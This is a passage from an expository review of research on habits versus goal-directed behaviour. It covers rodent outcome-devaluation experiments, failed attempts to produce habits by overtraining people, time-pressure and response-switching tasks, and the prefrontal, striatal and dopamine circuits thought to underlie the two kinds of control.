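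Turner and Balleine then repeated the experiment with one change. In the last three sessions, pressing could earn a reward on only half of one signal's presentations, while the other signal remained reliable. Devaluation reduced pressing of the correct lever during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. Because the same rats produced both results, differences between animals, such as in general alertness, cannot easily explain them. The rats had also pressed less during the unreliable signal in training, but Turner and Balleine corrected for this by comparing each rat's pressing with its own earlier rate.

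Predictability seems to matter less when the signal is more noticeable. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele and colleagues kept the lever out of the chamber between trials so that its insertion was the signal to press, and the animals developed habits. When Thrailkill and Bouton's group later used lever insertion as the signal, habits developed whether or not every insertion led to food. With a six-second tone, a habit developed only if every tone led to food. Bouton suggests that unrewarded trials weaken the lever's connection with food less because the lever is so salient, but he acknowledges that the difference is not fully understood.

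Strong signals may also help explain why training with two actions and two outcomes does not always keep behavior goal-directed. In *Duration-specific effects of outcome devaluation in temporal control*, rats learned to press one lever after a two-second signal and another after an eight-second signal. One lever earned grain and the other earned sucrose. Overtraining made the rats insensitive to devaluation, although the size of the effect depended on which signal they had heard.

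### Rate of reward and alternation between outcomes

Hu and colleagues tested whether alternating between two levers is enough to keep rats goal-directed when they can't choose freely between them at any moment. They presented one lever at a time for five minutes, with pellets for one and a sucrose solution for the other. In the first experiment, a "rich" group could earn a reward every 15 seconds on average, and a "lean" group every 90 seconds. After 15 sessions, the lean rats pressed less for the devalued food, so alternation was enough to keep them goal-directed. The rich rats did not press less for it.

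The rich rats had also earned more rewards across both levers, around 1,400 compared with 470. In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues reversed these totals by changing how long each lever stayed in the chamber. Both groups were then sensitive to devaluation. Rich rats therefore lost sensitivity only after many rewards, while lean rats kept it even after around 1,400.

The first experiment does not firmly establish that the groups differed. The devaluation effect was significant in the lean group and not in the rich group, but the difference between the groups was not significant (*p* = 0.09), with only 12 rats in each. The second experiment did not isolate the number of rewards, because reversing the totals meant that lean rats spent about 24 minutes with each lever at a stretch and rich rats about one minute.

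In a third experiment, rats earned 235 pellets on a lever with the rich schedule and 700 on a lever with the lean schedule. Devaluation reduced pressing on both levers, and more on the rich one. Yet rats with the aversion also kept pressing the rich lever at a higher proportion of their normal rate than the lean one. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards quickly strengthen both systems, so devaluing the food removes the goal-directed part of the pressing and leaves the habitual part. They describe this explanation as speculative.

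The number of rewards does not predict on its own whether a rat will form a habit:

| Experiment | Conditions | Rewards per action | Did devaluation reduce the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1982 | One lever, every press rewarded | 100 | Yes |
| Adams, 1982 | One lever, every press rewarded | 500 | No |
| Turner and Balleine | Two levers, one food, reliable signals | About 215 at most | No |
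| Hu and colleagues | Two levers, two foods, rich schedule | About 235 | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Two levers, two foods, rich schedule | About 700 | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Two levers, two foods, lean schedule | About 235 or 700 | Yes |
| Thrailkill and colleagues, 2018 | One lever, food in half of the tones | About 1,054 | Yes |

None of the three explanations covers all of these results. Hu and colleagues point out that the memory in Pérez and Dickinson's theory would have to span long separate periods with each lever to register a correlation when the levers alternate. The theory would still have to explain why alternation did not keep rats on the rich schedule goal-directed after they had earned 700 rewards per lever. Predictability does not explain why rats on the lean schedule stayed goal-directed in Hu and colleagues' second experiment. Each lever stayed until the rat had earned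 a set number of rewards, so every lever insertion led to food, and lever insertion is the signal that most readily produced habits in Vandaele and colleagues' work. Bouton's account could perhaps accommodate this result if long, irregular waits between rewards keep the animal's attention on what it is doing, but nobody measured attention here.

Reward rate does not consistently predict habits either. Frequent reward was associated with habits in Hu and colleagues' first experiment, but in the 2020 experiment by Garr and others, only the rats on the richer schedule were goal-directed after moderate training. To reconcile these results, Hu and colleagues propose that rats on rich schedules become goal-directed sooner and then habitual sooner. If this is right, experimenters should compare several stages of training on each schedule rather than a single early and late test. The best evidence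 so far concerns predictability, because Thrailkill and colleagues held the number of rewards constant and Turner and Balleine found both habitual and goal-directed control in the same rats.

### Restoring goal-directed control

Even when overtraining has produced a habit, small changes can make the animal goal-directed again. Bouton reviews an experiment in which rats pressed for either grain or sucrose pellets until they had formed a habit. Some then had a single session in which pressing unexpectedly earned the other kind of pellet. Devaluing the original pellets then reduced pressing in those rats, but not in the others.

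The surprise can be unrelated to pressing. In another experiment, overtrained rats acquired an aversion to their usual pellets and later received a different food in their home cages for 30 minutes before the test. The different food also made their pressing sensitive to devaluation. Free pellets in a second chamber, on days between the last training sessions, had the same effect.

These results are good evidence that the rats had not forgotten what pressing produced. Eating an irrelevant food in the home cage cannot teach a rat that a lever in another room used to produce grain. The session with the other kind of pellet could not have taught this either, because pressing did not earn the original pellets in that session. The knowledge must have survived overtraining, and the surprise allowed the rats to use it.

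Moving the animal to a different place can also make a habitual response goal-directed again. Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a moderate amount of training in one chamber, then trained the same response for much longer in another chamber with a different smell, appearance and feel. They devalued the pellets in both. Pressing was habitual in the second chamber but goal-directed in the first. In a related experiment, rats were also goal-directed in a third chamber where they had never pressed before, so the result does not depend on returning to a place where pressing was originally goal-directed.

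Bouton compares this with the decline of pressing in extinction. An extinguished response often returns in a different place, which shows that extinction suppresses the original learning without erasing it. He proposes that habits suppress goal-directed control in the same way. The situation activates the habit, which inhibits the association between the response and its outcome. In an unfamiliar situation the habit is less active, so the older association can control behaviour again. Surprising food might have a similar effect by changing the situation or by renewing attention to the response.

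These results conflict with Pérez and Dickinson's model, which Bouton says assumes that habit learning erases knowledge of the action's outcome. But they do not prove that one system inhibits the other. The habit might instead add to the goal-directed tendency, in which case a new chamber would weaken the habit and make the remaining goal-directed part easier to see. If the two did add together, though, devaluation should still reduce pressing somewhat in the original chamber. Finding no reduction there would be better evidence for inhibition, provided the experiment is large enough to detect a small effect.

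Most of this work comes from Bouton's laboratory, but there is some independent support. According to Turner and Balleine, Nelson also restored goal-directed control by changing the size of the reward or the interval schedule.

Habits are also hard to erase. In another experiment that Bouton reviews, overtrained rats pressed without reward in a different chamber until they had almost stopped. When they went back to the original chamber, they started pressing again, and devaluing the reward still made no difference to how much they pressed.

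## Attempts to produce habits by overtraining people

Experiments on people have mostly failed to reproduce what Adams found in rats. The main exception is an experiment that Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009).

Their participants lay in a brain scanner and watched abstract images on a screen. One image meant that pressing a certain key could earn M&Ms, and another meant that a different key could earn Fritos corn chips. A reward became available every 10 seconds on average, and people could press as often as they liked. Sixteen participants trained for one day and 15 for three days. They then ate one of the two snacks until they no longer found it pleasant, and took a test in which pressing earned nothing. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had filled up on. The three-day group kept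 pressing for it, much like Adams's overtrained rats.

### Failures to replicate

Between 2011 and 2016, Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by overtraining people, and described the results in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Sixteen people in total would have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one estimated from the 2009 data. But small experiments can exaggerate effects, so the team put at least 24 people in each group.

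Two of the experiments used threats instead of food. A signal on the screen warned of an electric shock to one wrist in one experiment and a loud noise in one ear in the other. People could prevent the shock or noise by pressing the pedal on the same side. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist or removed one earpiece, leaving nothing to avoid on that side.

In another experiment, participants learned which of two keys earned a coin for each of four symbols. Two symbols appeared on all three days of training and the other two only on the last day. The experimenters then told participants that the stock market had crashed and that responding for some of the coins would now lose them points. The remaining two experiments, one in New York and one in Amsterdam, copied the 2009 procedure as closely as possible outside a scanner. The Amsterdam experiment used popcorn instead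 of Fritos.

| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per symbol | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | One or three days | 3.96 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | One or three days | 3.71 |

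In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome than for the valued one, and none of the experiments showed that longer training reduced this difference. The two avoidance experiments are inconclusive because their Bayes factors were near 1, which is little evidence either way. In one of these, the noise experiment, people with 48 trials differed from those with 4 in their sensitivity to devaluation (*p* = 0.028), but those with 96 trials did not, which is hard to explain by a habit that grows with practice. The other three experiments provide moderate evidence that training made no difference. The extra training was substantial. The three-day group in Amsterdam pressed about 11,400 times on average, compared with 2,100 in the one-day group.

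The Amsterdam participants also took a faster test, in which each image appeared for only 0.8 seconds and they had to press only for the snack they still wanted. On average they pressed on 22 of 27 trials for that snack and on fewer than 3 of 27 for the other, and the length of training again made no difference. The three-day group did agree more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Longer training had apparently made the action feel more automatic without making people less sensitive to whether they still wanted the snack.

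A difference in instructions may have contributed to the original result. Tricomi and colleagues told participants on the first day that they did not have to keep pressing if they no longer wanted a snack. The one-day group took the test that same day, but the three-day group took it two days later and may have forgotten the instruction. De Wit and colleagues repeated it every day, which could have kept their three-day groups goal-directed, although the researchers suspect this detail is minor.

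They also considered whether the noise and stress of the scanner had encouraged habits in the 2009 experiment. Later work makes this unlikely. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, repeated the experiment in several laboratories, and Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty all took part. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, repeated it in a scanner. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that in both studies devaluation reduced pressing by about as much after one day of training as after three.

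Three days may be too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. No laboratory experiment described here trained people in a devaluation task for anywhere near that long.

### Habits within a day, or incomplete devaluation

Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues both suggested that the task produces habits within a single day, which leaves little room for further training to add to them. When they looked at how much each person's pressing had changed after devaluation, they found that a minority of people accounted for most of the average reduction. The majority hardly changed, whether they had trained for one day or three. In Pool and colleagues' data, people who reported more emotional stress were also less likely to adjust their pressing. These analyses were not planned before the data were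 collected.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that most of these people were pressing for food they still wanted. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned during the test and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or to finish sooner, and others may have pressed because they were bored.

To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money. Their participants pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which were equally valuable and added to a payment of up to €15. One group completed two blocks of training in a day, and the other completed 12 blocks over three days. A message then announced a crisis that would make one of the two outcomes reduce the payment from then on. Unlike a snack, this outcome would be unwelcome regardless of hunger, and participants had no reason to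 stockpile it. Of the 123 students who finished, 16 had not learned which image went with each outcome, leaving 107 for the analysis (55 with short training and 52 with long training).

Both groups pressed much less for the outcome that now cost them money. The effect of devaluation did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.17), but the Bayes factor of 1.62 was only weak evidence against a difference.

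The comparison with the earlier studies depends on a score for each person:

adaptation index = change in pressing for the valued outcome − change in pressing for the devalued outcome,

where each change is the rate of pressing after devaluation minus the rate before. A score near zero means that the person treated the two outcomes alike, and a positive score means that pressing fell more for the devalued one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then used a cluster analysis, which looks for separate groups in the distribution of scores. They had predicted a single goal-directed group. The analysis instead found two, with 71 people who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. Even so, most people were now in the sensitive group, and most of the 36 still had scores above zero.

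Longer training also seemed to make people more sensitive. The sensitive group included 40 of the 52 people with long training (77%) and 31 of the 55 with short training (56%), a difference that just reached significance (*p* = 0.04). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people with more practice understood the task better and were less confused when the rules changed. If habits were already close to their maximum after a single day, more training should not have reduced them.

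Like the difference scores described earlier, the adaptation index is flawed because it depends on how much a person tends to press. In their own data, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the analysis had placed some people in the insensitive group because they had pressed so little to begin with, even though they never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test.

They also reanalysed the two food studies and found that people whose liking for the devalued food fell more, relative to the other food, also reduced their pressing for it more. The correlation was 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues', compared with 0.32 between liking and behaviour in the money experiment. Changes in hunger did not predict behaviour in either food study, so asking people whether they are full is a poor check on whether the food has lost its value.

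These correlations (0.20 to 0.32) support the argument that some apparent habits were goal-directed, but liking accounts for only about 4% to 10% of the variation in people's ranks on the adaptation index. Ratings on a short scale are imprecise, so the true relationship could be stronger, but the data do not show that incomplete devaluation explains most of the insensitivity. The money experiment also changed both the reward and the method of devaluation, and had no comparison group that earned food. An explicit warning about losing money might encourage people to think about their goals in a way that a full stomach does not.

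Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also argue that a valid measure of habit must increase with training, and they doubt the snack task partly because it fails this requirement. The requirement is reasonable if one is already confident that training strengthens habits. But researchers who adopt it cannot use the measures they accept to test whether training strengthens habits, because they would reject any measure that did not increase with training.

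Perhaps their strongest objection to the task is that people can take as long as they like to respond, which gives them time to override a habit.

### Limiting the time to respond

If a practised response is ready before a person can work out what to do, it should intrude most when there is little time. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) used this idea in the experiment described earlier, in which they changed the correct keys for some familiar symbols. People heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond on the fourth. The experimenters controlled how long each person had to prepare by varying when the symbol appeared, rather than by telling people to hurry.

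Vázquez-Millán and colleagues write that participants had trained for either one session or four days. Those who trained for four days gave the old response more often, but only when they had little time to prepare. This is some of the clearest evidence that repetition affects people in a way that a self-paced test can miss.

Hardwick and colleagues used a remapping task, in which the experimenter changes which response is correct. Besides having a time limit, this task differs from a devaluation test because the outcome keeps its value and people must replace a response instead of withholding it. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the two kinds of test in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, using the same training and time limits for both.

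Participants played an online game as a character called Sam, who liked meeting people and being in nature. Each of four organisations, shown as coloured buildings, offered Sam one of these outcomes if the player contacted it in the right way, by telephone or by bicycle. Participants practised for six sessions, or 1,440 trials in total. In the test, they had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

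For 28 of the participants, two of the organisations now wanted Sam to contact them in the other way. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, people were right on 89% of trials for the unchanged organisations but only 64% for the changed ones. They gave the old response 19 percentage points less often when they had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and 28 points less often with more than 1.1 seconds.

The other 29 participants learned that Sam was now bored with one of the outcomes, so they should ignore the organisations that provided it. They did so on about 83% of trials even with the least time to prepare, and extra time did not help. They pressed for the devalued outcome slightly more often when they had more time, largely because two people did the opposite of what they were told.

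Rafei and colleagues also calculated a habit index that takes account of how often people responded when they should have:

habit index = 1 − [*P*(press | valued) − *P*(press | devalued)].

They used a similar index for remapping. With more time, the index fell from 0.50 to about 0.10 in the remapping task, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 in the devaluation task. In the devaluation task, people with little time often failed to respond even for the valued outcome. More time increased presses for the valued outcome, which lowers the index even if presses for the devalued outcome stay the same. The small fall therefore does not mean that people became better at resisting the practised response.

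Lack of knowledge could also explain some of the presses. Participants correctly identified an organisation's outcome 93% of the time before training, but only 79% of the time after six sessions. Those who remembered less tended to be less sensitive to devaluation. Rafei and colleagues corrected the mistakes before the test, but suspect that the knowledge remained weak. People could play the game well by learning which response earned points, without paying much attention to whether Sam met people or saw a landscape.

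The experiment had no group with short training, so it cannot show how much the six sessions contributed to the early errors. People may also have found the new rule hard to recall quickly simply because it was new. Hardwick and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of the effect of training, because people had to learn a new rule after either short or long training, and those with long training made more errors when hurried.

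Rafei and colleagues describe work by Du and Haith (2025), who compared switching to a new response with withholding a response, both under time pressure. After one day of training, the evidence for habits was much stronger when people had to switch. Longer practice affected withholding only for associations that people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. This may be because people had practised these for years, but such associations could also differ in other ways from a link between a coloured building and a key.

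### The cost of switching responses

Researchers can also look for interference when people make the correct choice. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) trained people for three days to feed cookies to one of two aliens. Feeding the correct alien earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, while feeding the other earned a coin worth 5. Some cookies appeared far more often in training than others, so each person practised some responses much more than others. They had 0.6 seconds to respond.

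The experimenters then announced that gold, for example, was worth nothing. The correct response was now to give the other alien the cookies that used to earn gold, and take the coin. This test combines devaluation with a need to switch, so a person who stopped responding would score no points.

In training, people were faster and more accurate with the heavily practised cookies. They lost this advantage when they had to switch, so their performance fell further for those cookies than for the others. Michiels and colleagues analysed 28 people in the first experiment and found the same pattern in a second with 25. They interpret the extra delay as the time needed to overcome a habit.

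The size of this cost depends on how fast people were before the switch. Suppose someone takes 350 milliseconds to give a heavily practised response, 400 to give a less practised one, and 450 to switch from either. The cost is 100 milliseconds for the heavily practised response and 50 for the other. A larger cost might therefore mean that the old response interfered with the new one, or only that practice sped up the old response but not the new one. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that switching was no worse for the heavily practised cookies in absolute terms, and that animal researchers use a stricter criterion. They argue that losing the benefit of practice is itself a sign of reduced flexibility.

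They also used magnetic stimulation to suppress activity in the left premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing actions. Accuracy improved both in training and after devaluation, so the stimulation may have improved attention or control in general rather than weakening habits.

### Preparing a response and deciding to make it

The results make more sense if practice can lead people to prepare a response automatically when they encounter a situation, while goal-directed control still determines what they do. In the remapping tasks, people with little time sometimes gave the old response before they could replace it, and people with more time usually gave the correct one. In the snack and money tasks, people could take their time and only had to stop pressing, so even a strong tendency to press might not have shown.

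This could also explain a result from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. De Wit and colleagues describe an earlier study in which patients and healthy volunteers performed equally well on an avoidance task after brief training. After longer training, the patients responded more often than the volunteers to avoid a shock that could no longer happen. Both groups may have formed equally strong habits that only the healthy volunteers could override. If so, failing a devaluation test is as much a sign of weak goal-directed control as of a strong habit.

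But an old response given under time pressure is not necessarily a habit in the sense used for rats. In a remapping task the reward keeps its value, and the person is mistaken about how to get it. Someone in a hurry might want the reward, recall the rule that used to work, and act on it, which would be a goal-directed action based on outdated knowledge. Time pressure alone cannot distinguish such an action from a response that the symbol triggered directly.

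It is also unclear whether the newer tasks all measure the same thing. Rafei and colleagues cite a study by Martínez-López and others that measured how often people made the old response by mistake in a remapping task, and how much they were delayed when switching responses in another task. The two measures were unrelated across participants.

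## The brain circuits behind the two kinds of control

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether an animal ignores devaluation because its habit is strong or because its goal-directed control is weak. Damaging or silencing parts of the brain can better distinguish these explanations, because the two kinds of control depend on partly different regions.

Most of this work concerns four brain regions in rats and mice. Two of them, the prelimbic cortex and the infralimbic cortex below it, are in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain. The other two, the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum, are the inner and outer parts of the upper striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from the cortex and helps to select actions. The dorsomedial part receives input from the prelimbic cortex, and the dorsolateral part from sensory and motor areas of cortex.

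### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The main prefrontal experiment is *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, which Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau published in 2003. They injected a toxin to kill nerve cells in the prelimbic cortex of some rats and the infralimbic cortex of others. Control rats had similar surgery without the toxin. Every rat then learned to press a lever in one chamber, where it earned about 500 rewards, and another lever in a different chamber, where it earned 50. One lever produced food pellets and the other a sucrose solution.

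Before each test, the rats had free access to one of the two rewards for an hour. They then spent 15 minutes with each lever, during which pressing earned nothing. The table shows whether devaluation reduced pressing.

| Group | Rats analysed | After 50 rewards | After about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 10 | Yes | No |
| Prelimbic damage | 10 | No | No |
| Infralimbic damage | 7 | Yes | Yes |

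In rats, prelimbic damage removed goal-directed control even after little training, and infralimbic damage prevented the habit that normally followed long training. This is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. It rules out the possibility that any prefrontal damage simply makes rats less flexible.

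The rats with prelimbic damage noticed that the reward had lost value. Like the others, they visited the food tray less during the test and refused more of the reward afterward. They also learned to press as quickly as the other groups.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Only seven rats had acceptable infralimbic damage. The two levers also differed in both schedule and amount of training. The heavily trained response spent 15 sessions on an interval schedule before moving to a ratio schedule, while the other was on ratio schedules throughout. The schedule may therefore have contributed to the habit in the control rats, but it cannot explain the differences between groups, since all three had the same training.

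### Damage to the striatum

A similar division appears in the striatum. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats to press for sucrose on interval schedules, then paired the sucrose with illness. Rats with and without dorsolateral damage came to avoid the sucrose equally, but only those with the damage pressed less in extinction. A second experiment added rats with dorsomedial damage, which kept pressing like the controls, so the effect depended on which part of the striatum was damaged. Both experiments used interval schedules to produce habits and did not compare short with long training.

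In experiments published in 2005, Yin and others found that damaging or silencing the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum made rats insensitive to devaluation after training that leaves normal rats goal-directed. They also found that rats could not learn which action produced which outcome when a type of receptor that nerve cells use to strengthen their connections was blocked in this region.

Researchers have also silenced the dorsolateral striatum temporarily. In *Inactivation of dorsolateral striatum enhances sensitivity to changes in the action–outcome contingency*, rats pressed for sucrose on interval schedules for ten days, then had an omission session in which pressing delayed the sucrose. Silencing the region helped the rats adapt to the new rule, and Manusky and colleagues later found the same in overtrained mice.

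The importance of the two regions in drug seeking seems to change with training. *Distinct cortico-striatal compartments drive competition between adaptive and automatized behavior* summarises evidence that early in training, silencing the dorsomedial striatum disrupts drug seeking and silencing the dorsolateral striatum does not, while the reverse is true after extensive training.

These regions work as part of larger circuits. *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning* reports an experiment on the connection between the prelimbic cortex and the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The experimenters damaged the prelimbic cortex on one side and the thalamus on the other, and cut the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Each rat still had one working copy of each region, but the two could not communicate directly.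 Devaluation affected these rats differently from controls, even though both groups had learned to press equally well.

### Learning in parallel

The lesion results suggest that the habit system and the goal-directed system both learn from early in training. Rats with prelimbic damage pressed normally after only 50 rewards, although they took no account of the reward's current value, so a link between situation and response had probably already formed. The damage may have made this link form faster than usual, but *Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, a thesis on rats, also found that the two systems can compete early in training.

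Long training seems to change which system controls lever pressing, without erasing what the goal-directed system has learned. A rat that loses its dorsolateral striatum before training may never form a habit, so its behaviour reveals little about what a normal overtrained rat still knows. In another 2003 experiment, Coutureau and Killcross therefore overtrained rats first and temporarily silenced their infralimbic cortex only for the test. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Silencing the dorsolateral striatum had the same effect in Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice, as did surprising rewards in the overtrained rats that Bouton describes.

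Killcross and Coutureau thought that habits are probably stored in the dorsolateral striatum rather than the infralimbic cortex. They thought the infralimbic cortex more likely allows habits to override goal-directed actions, perhaps by inhibiting the prelimbic cortex.

The prelimbic cortex may not be a permanent store either. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) found that its contribution was temporary in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*. The thesis, using reversible inactivation, likewise concluded that this region is crucial while rats acquire a goal-directed response but not for long afterwards. The prelimbic cortex probably helps other regions, such as the dorsomedial striatum, learn the connection between response and outcome.

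### Shifting between modes in the same mouse

If both systems keep what they have learned, an animal should be able to switch between them without further training. Gremel and Costa (2013), in *Orbitofrontal and striatal circuits dynamically encode the shift between goal-directed and habitual actions*, showed this in mice. Each mouse pressed a lever for the same food in two contexts, on a random ratio schedule in one and a random interval schedule in the other. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the ratio context but not in the interval context. The same mice were therefore goal-directed in one context and habitual in the other, so differences between animals cannot explain the result.

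Gremel and Costa also recorded from nerve cells as the mice shifted between goal-directed and habitual pressing, and found that the same cells behaved differently in the two modes. During goal-directed pressing, the dorsomedial striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the front of the brain, were more engaged, and the dorsolateral striatum less so. Inhibiting the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted goal-directed pressing, which suggests that its activity contributed to the shift.

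The role of the orbitofrontal cortex is less clear in rats. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the effect of devaluation on responses to signals for food, but not on actions that earned food. The two studies used different species and interfered with the region in different ways, so they do not necessarily conflict.

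*Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* reports the same two-context test in mice with premotor cortex damage. These mice acted habitually in both contexts, although they ate as much as other mice when the experimenters devalued the food. In the control mice, the difference between contexts was only just significant (*p* = 0.05). Even so, the result suggests that goal-directed control also needs regions outside the usual four.

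### A dopamine signal for repetition

Lesions can show which brain regions a habit needs, but not what causes the animal to learn it. Dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells release, is probably part of the cause. *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation* (Faure, Haberland and colleagues, 2005) showed that rats need the dopamine supply to the dorsal striatum to form habits.

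The usual theory is that dopamine signals a reward prediction error:

reward prediction error = reward received − reward expected.

A better reward than expected strengthens the action that led to it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found evidence for a second signal in mice, which depends on how predictable an action is. In a simplified form,

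action prediction error = 1 − predicted probability of the action taken.

Suppose a mouse turns left half the time when it hears a high tone. If it has learned to predict its own behaviour, each left turn produces a prediction error of 0.5. Once it turns left 95% of the time, the error is 0.05. The error does not depend on the size of the reward, so this signal would strengthen the link between tone and turn regardless of how much reward followed.

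Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to choose a port on the left or right for a reward after hearing a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and this response shrank as the mouse learned the task. Changes in speed and turning angle did not account for most of the decline. The response grew again when white noise replaced the familiar tones, even though the movement was still familiar. A larger or smaller reward than expected made no significant difference. In the ventral striatum, further forward, dopamine responded to reward as the usual theory predicts.

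Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice after particular sounds. Over the session, the mice became more likely to make that choice after those sounds. They were no more likely to make it on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine seems to have affected learning rather than directly causing the movement. Triggering release when the mice found out the outcome of their choice had no effect.

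In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a system that learned only from repetition kept choosing left and right at random when on its own, because it had only random choices to repeat. A system that learned from reward could master the task, and the two together learned faster than the reward system alone. Consistent with this, silencing the tail of the striatum in mice had little effect early in training, but an increasing effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

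These two signals resemble Thorndike's laws of effect and exercise. Reward first makes an animal favour one response, and repetition then strengthens it, even if the reward no longer matters. This could explain how reward training produces a response that is insensitive to reward.

However, Greenstreet and colleagues did not test whether the mice were sensitive to devaluation. The link to habits that are insensitive to devaluation comes from models in which associations learned through repetition do not depend on the outcome's value. Yin and colleagues also damaged a different part of the striatum, not the tail. Just in front of the tail, in the rear of the dorsolateral striatum, Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine responses to reward. They suggest that movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the dorsolateral striatum may carry the same kind of teaching signal, but this needs testing.

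Other laboratories have proposed that dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals unexpected threats. Greenstreet and colleagues saw dopamine responses to threat in the same mice, although triggering dopamine release did not make them avoid a place. Separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals.

Dopamine elsewhere in the striatum also signals more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded it while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another, a form of latent learning. Dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reflected errors in predicting both these cues and reward. The inner and outer striatum therefore do not divide neatly into one region that learns from reward and another that learns from everything else.

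### The posterior putamen in people

The human counterpart of the rodent dorsolateral striatum is the posterior putamen. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activity in this region during training predicts who will later ignore devaluation. The study analysed 199 people, 55 of whom had psychiatric diagnoses.

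In a study by Johri and colleagues, participants lay in a scanner and swiped a trackball left or right to collect gold and silver coins. They then learned that the piggy bank for one kind of coin was full, and spent 90 seconds swiping without feedback. Some swiped almost only for the other coin, while others divided their swipes about equally. The researchers classed the first group as goal-directed and the second as habitual. They had excluded people who kept choosing the devalued coin when they could pick coins directly, so the habitual group apparently understood the change.

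A classifier using activity patterns in the left posterior putamen during training predicted whether a person was habitual or goal-directed with about 63% accuracy in 108 healthy people, compared with about 50% for guessing. Johri and colleagues then tested it on new people. Given a random pair of one habitual and one goal-directed person, it would rank them correctly about 67% of the time among 36 other healthy people and 74% of the time among the patients.

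The result supports a role for this region in human habits, but the prediction is modest and the evidence is correlational. Because Johri and colleagues used a single devaluation test, they could not tell whether the activity reflected a lasting trait or a temporary state. They also found no reliable difference in the prefrontal cortex or in the caudate, which includes the human counterpart of the dorsomedial striatum. The study therefore supports only the habit side of the division found in rodents.

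The unresponsive participants may not have formed habits. They trained for only 12 to 20 minutes, and on a random ratio schedule, which tends to preserve goal-directed control in rodents. People who knew less about which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be classed as habitual, so some may not have learned enough to adjust. The classifier still performed better than chance after Johri and colleagues corrected for task-related, psychological and demographic differences, so poor knowledge is less likely to explain the whole result.

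### Objections to a clean division

*Coding Dynamics of the Striatal Networks During Learning* decoded rats' behaviour in a spatial task from neural recordings, and found that activity in both the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum supported performance at every stage of learning. This is evidence against a gradual transfer of activity from one region to the other. Their relative influence on choices could still change during learning, since a region can remain active without controlling the choice.

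The dorsolateral striatum may organise transitions between responses in general, with habits as one result. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* points out that the region encodes sequences of innate behaviour as well as learned ones. Mice with damage there moved from one behaviour to the next more randomly than other mice. A role in organising transitions could explain why damage to the region disrupts habits, but sensitivity to devaluation returns only if the goal-directed system elsewhere is intact.

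The prefrontal regions matter more in some tasks than in others. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, the two parts of the striatum had opposite effects on how rats learned a skilled sequence of actions, but damage to the prelimbic or infralimbic cortex made no difference. Sharpe and Killcross (2018) note in *Modulation of Attention and Action in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* that theories of the medial prefrontal cortex differ depending on whether they come from experiments with rewards or with unpleasant events. Labels such as "goal-directed region" may therefore describe a region's role in lever-pressing tests better than its general role.

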